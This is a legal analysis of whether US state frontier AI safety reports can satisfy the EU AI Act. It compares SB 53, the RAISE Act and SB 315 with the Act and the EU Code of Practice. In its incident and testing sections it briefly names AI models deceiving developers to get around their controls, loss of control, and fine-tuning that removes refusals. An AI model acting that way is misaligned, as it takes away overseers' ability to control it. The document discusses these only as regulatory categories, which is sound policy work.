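# Can US frontier AI safety reports count as compliance with the EU AI Act?

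## The two sets of duties and the question of recognition

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, to document how they identify and address the models' dangers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is subject to both EU and state law. In California, it must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to a state office. If it offers the same model in the EU, it must also assess and reduce the model's risks, keep technical documentation ready for the European Commission, and report serious incidents to the Commission.

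These duties overlap a good deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine include a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS says this is largely because many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups worked on the rules on both sides of the Atlantic.

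US frontier AI safety reports do not automatically count as compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act has no equivalence clause for frontier models, meaning a provision that accepts compliance with another body of law as compliance with the Act. A company might instead show the Commission, document by document, that its US reports meet the Act's requirements, or rely on a code of practice or technical standard that incorporates US material. The other options require government action: a legal measure by the Commission, an agreement between the EU and the United States, or an amendment of the Act.

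### What the AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as scoring exams. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. A model's duties depend partly on how many floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, were used to train it. According to CSIS, the basic duties start at roughly 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

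The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers based inside or outside the EU.

Three articles contain the main obligations. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of that article, which requires every provider to keep technical documentation up to date, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate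 the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission supervises all this itself, through a part of its staff known as the AI Office. Under the definition in Article 3, every mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, not an independent agency.

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A provider that launches a new model in Europe today must therefore meet all the Chapter V duties from the first day, but may still have time to meet them for an older model.

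A law amending the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), came into force on 27 July 2026. Some earlier commentary describes Commission powers that no longer exist.

### How the EU fills in the details

The AI Act is an EU regulation. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that a regulation binds companies directly, whereas a directive tells member states to pass their own laws. A regulation's articles and annexes are binding. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front, set out its purpose, and the EU's courts rely heavily on them when interpreting the articles.

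Changing the Act's articles requires the full legislative process, in which the Commission proposes a change and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (ministers from the member states) must both agree to it. For smaller matters, the Act gives the Commission two instruments that don't require this full process.

A delegated act supplements the law or amends non-essential parts of it. For example, Article 53(6) allows the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII, which list the minimum contents of a model's documentation, to keep up with technology. The Commission could add an item to those lists, but it couldn't use this power to abolish the duty to keep documentation, because that duty is in Article 53 itself.

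An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing it. The standard example is common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission may write itself if Europe's standards bodies fail to deliver suitable ones. Both kinds of act are binding, and the Commission can adopt either only within the limits of the article that empowers it.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law takes it to comply unless someone shows otherwise. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If such a standard set out how to record the results of model evaluations, the law would presume that the records of a provider following it were adequate, and the Commission would have to show that they were not. A provider with its own method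 would have to persuade the Commission that the method works. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on evaluation records would not help with the copyright policy.

Presumptions matter a lot in this law because its articles are so general. Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior of technical standards. Whoever writes those standards decides much of what compliance means in practice, which is one reason American companies might care about European standards.

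### The three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and its legislature then replaced the text with one that closely tracks California's. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies SB 315 as the first to require a yearly independent audit.

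All three use the same thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

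The laws also cover a narrower range of risks than the AI Act. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

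These duties produce four kinds of document, which are the US frontier disclosures whose standing in Europe is in question. The frontier AI framework describes how a large developer sets danger thresholds, tests against them and secures its unreleased models. A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model, and for large developers it includes summaries of the risk assessments. Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models go to the state in confidence, normally every three months. Incident reports also go to the state in confidence.

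Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which differ mostly in timing and additional requirements.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
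| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In early December 2026, only California's law is producing documents. The state's emergency services office, Cal OES, runs a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which is linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's financial regulator has opened registration ahead of the 1 January deadline. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The Illinois audit reports might interest a European regulator more than anything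 a company writes about itself, but they are more than a year away.

Fewer companies could gain from recognition because the American threshold is 10^26 operations, while the European one is 10^25. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026, from OpenAI and xAI, and around fifteen more between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably too low, since developers rarely publish their training compute. Still, a company whose models all fall between the thresholds must meet all the EU's systemic-risk duties and has no state-mandated report to offer.

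Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe releases. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None had displaced the state laws by mid-November, when New York was still preparing to enforce its own.

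By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If that happened, the American reports might continue under a federal statute, change in content, or stop. A European arrangement that referred to SB 53 by name would then be of little use. It would be more likely to remain useful if it instead described the kind of document it accepts.

### Three meanings of recognition

People who ask whether Europe could "recognise" US safety reports may have different kinds of recognition in mind. The state laws already contain working examples of two of them.

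The most generous form of recognition is equivalence, where a regulator accepts the other side's *rule* in place of its own. California has such a clause for incident reporting. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated rule, California treats it as compliant to the extent that it does. The state keeps some control, because breaking the federal rule becomes a violation of California law and the office must withdraw the designation if the rule stops qualifying. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same clause, except that the developer must also send New York copies of its federal reports. Illinois has a version too. All of these clauses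 cover US federal rules, and none mentions foreign law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from February, would shield developers from liability for certain harms if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements would count as having met those conditions. Illinois would thus be recognizing EU requirements, whereas US companies would need the EU to recognize American ones.

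Recognition as a filing is more modest. The regulator keeps its own rule but accepts a document the company wrote for another purpose, provided it contains the required information. SB 53 does this with system cards, the long technical reports that developers already publish with new models. A company that puts the required details in its system card does not need to write a separate transparency report, but it is still in breach if the card leaves any of them out.

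Recognising a foreign document as evidence requires the least of the regulator, which reads it and gives it whatever weight it deserves. Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, providers that follow neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A safety framework from California could serve as evidence in that demonstration, though the Commission could still find it insufficient.

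The three kinds of recognition would have different effects if a model, acting without human supervision, carried out a cyberattack that disabled part of a European power grid and did more than $1 billion of damage without putting anyone's life at risk. California gives the developer 15 days to report such an incident. The EU's code of practice, in CSIS's summary, gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If Europe accepted the Californian rule as equivalent, a report on day 14 would be on time. If it accepted only the Californian form as a filing, the developer could send the Commission the same form, but by day two and with anything else the European rules require. If it accepted the form only as evidence, the form might help show that the company has a working system for noticing and reporting incidents, but the company's duty to report this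 one to the Commission would not change.

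## What the Act says about equivalence, and what it leaves out

Several provisions of the AI Act give companies credit for complying with another law. Wherever that credit changes what a company has to do, the other law is an EU law. Article 39 allows some foreign bodies to test high-risk systems, but only against the EU's own requirements.

### Credit for following other EU laws

The broadest of these rules, Article 2(13), is only a few months old. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the Act, and it applies to high-risk AI systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. If the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as a particular duty in the Act, the Commission may limit that duty, as long as the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that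 specify the systems, the duties and the conditions.

If the EU's medical device rules already required risk management as thorough as Article 9 of the Act does, a delegated act could exempt the maker of an AI tool that reads X-rays from some or all of Article 9. The maker would not have to argue to a regulator that the rules are equivalent, because the Commission would have decided that in advance for every product of that kind.

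This is effectively an equivalence clause, though the Act doesn't call it one. It doesn't help a US frontier developer, because the equivalent protection has to come from one of the EU laws in Section A of Annex I. Even a European developer couldn't use the clause for a model, because the Commission may limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and the duties on models are in Articles 53 to 55.

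Article 27(4) lets organisations reuse parts of an existing document, which is closer to what a company with a finished Californian safety framework might want. Some organisations must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Many will already have written a data protection impact assessment under the EU's GDPR. If that assessment already meets one of the Article 27 obligations, the organisation may refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the new assessment. The AI Office must provide a template that leaves room for such cross-references where relevant.

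Under Article 27(4), the EU accepts one document for two purposes, but both purposes come from EU law. The article also covers only organisations that use AI systems (deployers), so companies that provide models cannot rely on it.

Article 42 contains two rules on cybersecurity, but neither affects models with systemic risk, whose cybersecurity duty is in Article 55. Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as the certificate or statement covers them. Article 42(3), new in 2026, concerns high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If they satisfy the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, the AI Act deems them to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According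 to a recital in the amending regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and lawmakers repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

Recital 118 is the Act's only passage on equivalence that covers models. It concerns models embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Services Act requires these platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. According to the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 118*, the AI Act's corresponding obligations for these models "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

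Google could benefit from this presumption for a model built into its search engine. But it would earn the presumption by managing risk under the Digital Services Act, and its California filings would make no difference. The presumption also applies only to the extent that the model is part of the platform, so Google could not rely on recital 118 when selling software companies access to the same model.

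The presumption is also weak because it appears only in a recital, not in the binding text of Articles 53 to 55. A provider that relies on it therefore depends on the Commission, and in the end the courts, to read those articles generously.

Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment takes a similar approach to AI *systems* in these platforms. It makes the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards and enforce the AI Act. The recital adds that authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Given this limit on using information across two of its own laws, the EU seems unlikely to have intended reports under a foreign law to count automatically.

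### The exemption for foreign public authorities

One provision, Article 2(4), does depend on safeguards in a foreign country. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, it exempts international organisations and public authorities in third countries when they use AI systems under cooperation or agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and the courts. The exemption applies only if the country or organisation provides adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights and freedoms.

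An American police agency might qualify if it used a face-matching system while helping a European force under such an agreement, but a company such as OpenAI would not. Article 2(4) also differs from an equivalence clause because it exempts certain public bodies from the Act whether or not they follow similar rules, and it does not specify who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. At most, it shows that lawmakers considered foreign safeguards when they set the Act's scope and gave them weight in one narrow setting.

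### How the GDPR and EMIR treat foreign rules

Other EU laws have proper third-country clauses. Article 45 of the GDPR (European Union, consolidated text) governs transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. EMIR (European Union, 2025, consolidated text) regulates derivatives and the clearing houses that stand between the two sides of a trade and bear the loss if one side defaults. Article 25 of EMIR covers foreign clearing houses, and Article 13 covers derivatives that do not go through a clearing house. ESMA, in the table, is the European Securities and Markets Authority.

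| | GDPR, Article 45 | EMIR, Article 13 | EMIR, Articles 25 and 25a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission for the country, then ESMA for each clearing house |
| Test | An adequate level of data protection, judged on the law, its enforcement and the country's international commitments | Equivalent rules and professional secrecy, with effective and fair enforcement | Equivalent binding rules, effective supervision and, normally, a system for recognising foreign clearing houses in return |
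| Effect | Transfers need no specific authorisation | Both parties count as having fulfilled EMIR's duties if at least one is subject to the foreign rules | The clearing house may serve EU members and trading venues; a systemically important one may also get credit for following its home rules |
| Review | At least every four years | No fixed interval | ESMA reviews each recognition at least every five years |

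The GDPR is a poor model for recognizing safety reports, though people often cite it when they discuss recognition. The European Commission says an adequacy decision means that transfers of data to the foreign country are treated like transfers within the EU. This removes an obstacle to sending data, but it doesn't make compliance with foreign law count as compliance with the GDPR. *Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision*, from the Office for Personal Data Protection of the Slovak Republic, lists a decision for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Even with that decision in place, an American company subject to the GDPR still has to follow it.

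Article 45 lets the Commission make a decision about a territory or a sector within a country, which could arguably cover a single US state. That would suit the US, where California, New York and Illinois have safety laws but there is no federal one. A clause that recognised only whole countries would be hard to use there.

Article 13 of EMIR is much closer to what frontier developers would want. Its title refers to avoiding "duplicative or conflicting rules", which is exactly what they complain about. Once the Commission has declared a country's arrangements equivalent, the parties to a trade "shall be deemed to have fulfilled" the EU's obligations.

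The EU has already used this clause for the United States. The European Commission (2023) lists a 2017 decision that recognised American arrangements for derivatives transactions supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The decision declared them equivalent to "certain requirements" of EMIR's Article 11, which sets out how parties must manage the risks of these trades. EU recognition can therefore be limited to some of a law's requirements and to activity that one American regulator supervises.

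Foreign clearing houses face a longer process. The Commission first decides whether the country's rules and supervision are good enough. Each clearing house then applies to ESMA. ESMA checks, among other things, that the home authorities supervise the clearing house effectively and that cooperation arrangements with those authorities are in place. It has 180 working days from a complete application to give its decision and reasons.

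If ESMA finds a clearing house systemically important to the EU, the clearing house must meet EMIR's own requirements, but it may ask ESMA to accept its compliance with home-country rules as satisfying them. ESMA calls this "comparable compliance". The clearing house must supply facts and reasons to support its request, which ESMA can grant in full or in part. ESMA keeps its powers to investigate, and can withdraw its acceptance if the clearing house stops meeting the conditions and fails to fix the problem in time. In an extreme case, the Commission can require a clearing house to obtain full EU authorisation to keep offering particular services in the EU.

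Under EMIR, the EU defers less to a foreign firm's home regulator when the firm could do more damage in Europe. This is an awkward precedent for frontier AI, because every model that triggers the American laws is also well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the EU treated models the way it treats clearing houses, it would check the models with American safety reports most closely.

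Equivalence can also be temporary. In February 2022, the Commission adopted a new decision on British clearing houses that would expire on 30 June 2025. According to a 2025 EU decision, it did so because the previous period, which ran to June 2022, was too short for the EU to build enough clearing capacity of its own. How long British firms kept their access therefore depended on the EU's plans for its own industry as well as on the quality of British rules.

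### What Chapter V lacks

No article in Chapter V of the AI Act empowers the Commission, or anyone else, to declare a foreign law on AI models equivalent, and none sets a test for comparing foreign law with the Act. Without such a test, there is no way to say whether a US state law that covers only catastrophic risks could qualify in full, in part or not at all.

Most importantly, Chapter V has no provision like Article 13 of EMIR, which deems a company to have fulfilled its EU obligations. Even if the Commission concluded that SB 53 protects Europeans very well, a provider that followed only SB 53 would still be in breach of any Chapter V duty it had not met.

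EMIR also requires the foreign country to protect professional secrecy as well as the EU does (Article 13) and regulators to cooperate (Article 25), and both requirements would matter here. The Commission could hardly accept the confidential US filings on incidents and internal use in place of reports to itself without an arrangement for seeing them, and Chapter V provides for no such arrangement with Cal OES or New York's financial regulator. Chapter V also has no procedure for withdrawing recognition, which the EU would need if Congress overrode the state laws.

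### How much to infer from the silence

The argument from the Act's silence is fairly strong, though lawyers are often wary of such arguments because a legislature can leave something out for many reasons. When EU lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024, they already had working examples of third-country clauses in EMIR (2012) and the GDPR (2016). In July 2026, more than nine months after California's SB 53 became law, they added an equivalence clause to the Act but limited it to EU product law.

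The omission of equivalence from the Act in 2024 is weaker evidence that lawmakers opposed it than its omission from the 2026 amendment. When the Act passed, no US state had a frontier AI law for Europe to recognise, so lawmakers had little reason to consider equivalence. But in 2026 they were mainly dealing with other problems, such as late standards for high-risk systems, and none of the amendment's 47 recitals discusses foreign AI laws. They may never have considered equivalence, so even the 2026 omission is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote against it would have been.

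Lawmakers did, however, review the Commission's powers under Chapter V and reduce them. The Commission can no longer approve codes of practice by implementing act because, according to Recital 41 of the EU's amending regulation, lawmakers wanted it to impose uniform conditions of this kind only where strictly necessary. It would be odd for them to remove this written power but leave the Commission a much larger, unwritten power to accept foreign law in place of the Act.

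Article 2(1)(a) of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, makes a provider's location irrelevant, so a developer in San Francisco starts with the same duties as one in Paris.

Article 54 also requires foreign providers, and only them, to have an authorised representative in the EU. They must appoint the representative by written mandate before placing a model on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the mandate must empower the representative to verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its obligations under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55.

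If the representative has reason to consider that the provider is acting contrary to its obligations under the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why, according to the text that DATUREX reproduces. A US developer could meet every requirement of SB 53 and still lack a copyright policy, which Article 53 requires. Its representative could not excuse the gap by pointing to the developer's compliance in California. Lawmakers wrote Article 54 for foreign providers, and they gave them an extra obligation and no credit for home-country compliance.

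A rule missing from the AI Act can still exist elsewhere in EU law. The cybersecurity rule in Article 42(3), for example, was already law before lawmakers copied it into the Act, because another EU regulation contained it. But no other EU law gives credit for American frontier disclosures, so a US developer can't make the same argument.

The Act's silence on equivalence is close to decisive, because someone must have the power to grant equivalence and the Commission has only the powers that EU law gives it. But that silence doesn't prevent a company from giving a regulator a foreign document. A company needs no special power to do so as long as no rule forbids it, and Chapter V contains no such rule. Article 53(4) lets providers demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and doesn't specify where the evidence must come from.

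Article 27(4) does not seem to undermine this reading. It expressly permits deployers to reuse a data protection assessment when they put together one particular assessment, and its purpose is to save them work. Inferring that reuse is forbidden wherever lawmakers did not mention it seems to take that permission too far. It would be strange to read the article as stopping a different group of companies from reusing their own writing.

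A developer might copy the test results from its Californian transparency report into the technical documentation it keeps for the Commission. Nothing in the Act would entitle the Commission to reject those results merely because a Californian law prompted the company to publish them. The Commission could still find the tests too narrow or the description insufficiently detailed, and the developer would have to add whatever else Annex XI requires.

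## How much of the European duties a US safety report covers

A US safety report covers much of what Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk, but very little of what Article 53 requires on documentation, copyright and training data. Even for Article 55, it covers fewer risks than required, and in less detail.

Article 55 is brief. For example, it requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the article's duties into specific measures and deadlines. Its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary, but when it came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The table therefore compares the state laws with both the Act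 and the Code.

| | US state laws | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties also need revenue above $500 million | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission; no revenue test |
| Risks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Systemic risks "at Union level", including weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation |
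| Model evaluation | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | State-of-the-art testing, with full results for the AI Office |
| Cybersecurity | A description of how the developer secures unreleased model weights | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
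| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | A few basic facts | Architecture, training process, data, computing power, energy use and more |
| Information for downstream companies (Annex XII) | Intended uses, restrictions, languages and output types | What a company needs to build on the model and understand its limits |
| Copyright policy | None | A policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Training-content summary | None in the frontier AI laws | A public summary on the AI Office's template |
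| Audience | Frameworks and model reports are public; incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential | Most documents go to the AI Office in confidence; the training summary is public |
| Audit | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | No audit of compliance, but outside experts normally test the model |

### Thresholds and risks

The thresholds determine which companies have a US report to send and how much it contains. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer, even one that has only started training its model, must report critical safety incidents and publish seven basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

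A start-up that earns $100 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations needs to include only the seven facts in its public report in California. In the EU, it must meet every duty in Article 55, although the Code lets smaller companies put less detail in their model reports. The European Commission considers criteria such as a model's test results, number of users and access to tools when it decides whether to designate a model below the EU threshold.

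The difference in which risks are covered is harder to fix. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that all three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*).

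The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The state laws have counterparts for the first three but not for manipulation, such as using a model to mislead voters on a large scale. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to privacy, mental health or democratic processes.

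Even the shared categories differ in scope. California counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model to write ransomware and attacks hundreds of hospitals, one at a time, causing a few million dollars in damage at each. A framework could omit this scenario and still comply with SB 53, because people are directing the attacks and no single one comes near $1 billion in damage. Under the Code, the scenario clearly belongs to cyber offence, which includes making large-scale attacks much easier for malicious people.

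California also excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form, and harm from lawful activity by the US federal government. The Code has no such exclusions. A developer that used these exclusions to leave a harm out of its Californian assessment would still have to consider it for the EU.

The phrase "at Union level" in Article 55 probably matters less than it seems to. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in Los Angeles can also do so in Lyon, so the results of a biological weapons test are useful in both places. Facts about how people use the model in one place are less useful in another. For instance, a developer that has tested its safeguards only in English might not know how well they work for its Polish users.

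American documents sometimes cover more than EU law requires. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally. The Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, so a developer may have no EU duties for a model that never reaches that market, such as one kept inside the company. The Code also covers internal use, but only for models that fall under the Act.

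### Testing and security

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The New York State Senate text requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten. Both states require the developer to follow its own framework. Neither state sets a standard for the tests, so a developer that promised modest testing and carried it out would comply.

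The Code (Samwald et al.) requires tests that give accurate results, reflect how the model behaves outside the laboratory, and can be repeated by others. Testers must also try to draw out the model's full abilities, because a carelessly tested model can look weaker than it is. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. If a criminal group could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, testing only the public version, which still refuses, would not be enough. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most tests.

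The Code's Model Report must contain more detail than a Californian transparency report, which needs summaries of the risk assessments and their results. The Model Report must include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Commission could use those samples to check, for example, whether a model that failed a biology test lacked the knowledge or refused to answer.

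SB 53 requires developers only to state how far outside testers were involved, so a developer that used none would comply by saying so. The Code, by contrast, requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early for evaluators and found none.

The most important difference is in how they treat the decision to release a model. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before deployment, but it doesn't specify what result would rule out a release. Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. Its Model Report must justify that finding in detail and describe the conditions under which it would no longer hold. A Californian report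 could list every test result without including such a justification.

The Code also requires more updating than California law does. Signatories must update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. California requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model.

On cybersecurity, the state laws and the Code both focus on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Article 55 requires adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

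The Code requires a signatory to be able to resist attackers including insiders and a criminal team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack tools. Its measures include encrypted storage, background checks, restricted entry to data centres, and a review of who can access the weights, repeated at least every six months. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. A company with strong security could therefore comply without changing much, but it would have to show the Commission far more than it publishes in California.

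### Incidents

The state laws cover four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, and the second is death or injury from loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

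The EU's definition of a serious incident is mostly broader. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidelines (2025). "Indirectly" matters to model developers because their models often reach people through other companies' products. The draft guidelines do not cover the reporting duty for models with systemic risk, so the comparison below uses the Code's deadlines.

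| Event | California | New York and Illinois | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, below the catastrophic threshold | No report | No report | 2 days |
| Theft of model weights, with nobody hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| One death, with no weight theft or loss of control | No report | No report | 10 days |
| Serious harm to one person's health, with no weight theft or loss of control | No report | No report | 15 days |
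| Deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and raises catastrophic risk, with no harm yet | 15 days | 72 hours | No deadline, unless it also involves a serious cybersecurity breach |

The first four rows are the main problem for recognition. If a chatbot contributed to one user's death, a US developer would normally have no state incident report to forward, because the state laws would not require one. In the last row, a US report does exist, and the Commission may learn from it about something the Code's deadlines do not cover.

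Where US and EU rules both require a report, the deadlines differ. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. The Code's deadlines start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. New York's 72-hour deadline also starts with a reasonable belief, in this case that an incident has occurred. A report filed within New York's 72 hours would be early enough for most of the Code's deadlines, but it could be a day late for the two-day critical infrastructure deadline.

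The 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger to life is shorter than any reporting deadline in the Code. But the developer reports to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so it could comply without telling any European body.

California's form also has fewer items than the Code's first report. It has four: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The Code's first report has seven, including the people harmed, the chain of events and the developer's response. Under the Code, the developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model. California allows an amended report but doesn't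 require one.

### Documentation, copyright and training data

The state laws contain little that corresponds to Article 53. That article requires technical documentation that follows Annex XI and information for downstream companies that follows Annex XII (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

Annex XI requires documentation of the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data sources, training compute, and known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, it also requires a detailed account of evaluations and adversarial testing. A Californian transparency report supplies the release date, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The rest of Annex XI is mostly engineering information that the company already has but that no state law requires it to record.

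Annex XII is meant for companies that build products on the model. A hospital software firm, for example, needs to know what inputs the model accepts, how to connect it to other software and where it tends to fail. The Californian report covers the model's intended uses and supported languages, which is useful but much less than the firm needs. Developers' ordinary technical manuals probably provide much more of this information than their safety reports do.

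The Code's Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for the information required by both Article 53(1)(a) and (b), according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A US developer could copy the matching facts from its transparency report into the form and fill in the rest.

A company could not copy anything from its US safety report into the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. That policy must cover compliance with EU copyright law, including the rule that lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining. A company could comply fully with American copyright law and still have no procedure for finding and respecting those opt-outs.

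The training-content summary is a closer case. The frontier AI laws do not require one, but the official digest of SB 53 describes an existing Californian law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. Developers could reuse some of that information in the European summary, but a link to the Californian page would not be enough because the summary must follow the AI Office's template.

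### Who reads the documents and who checks them

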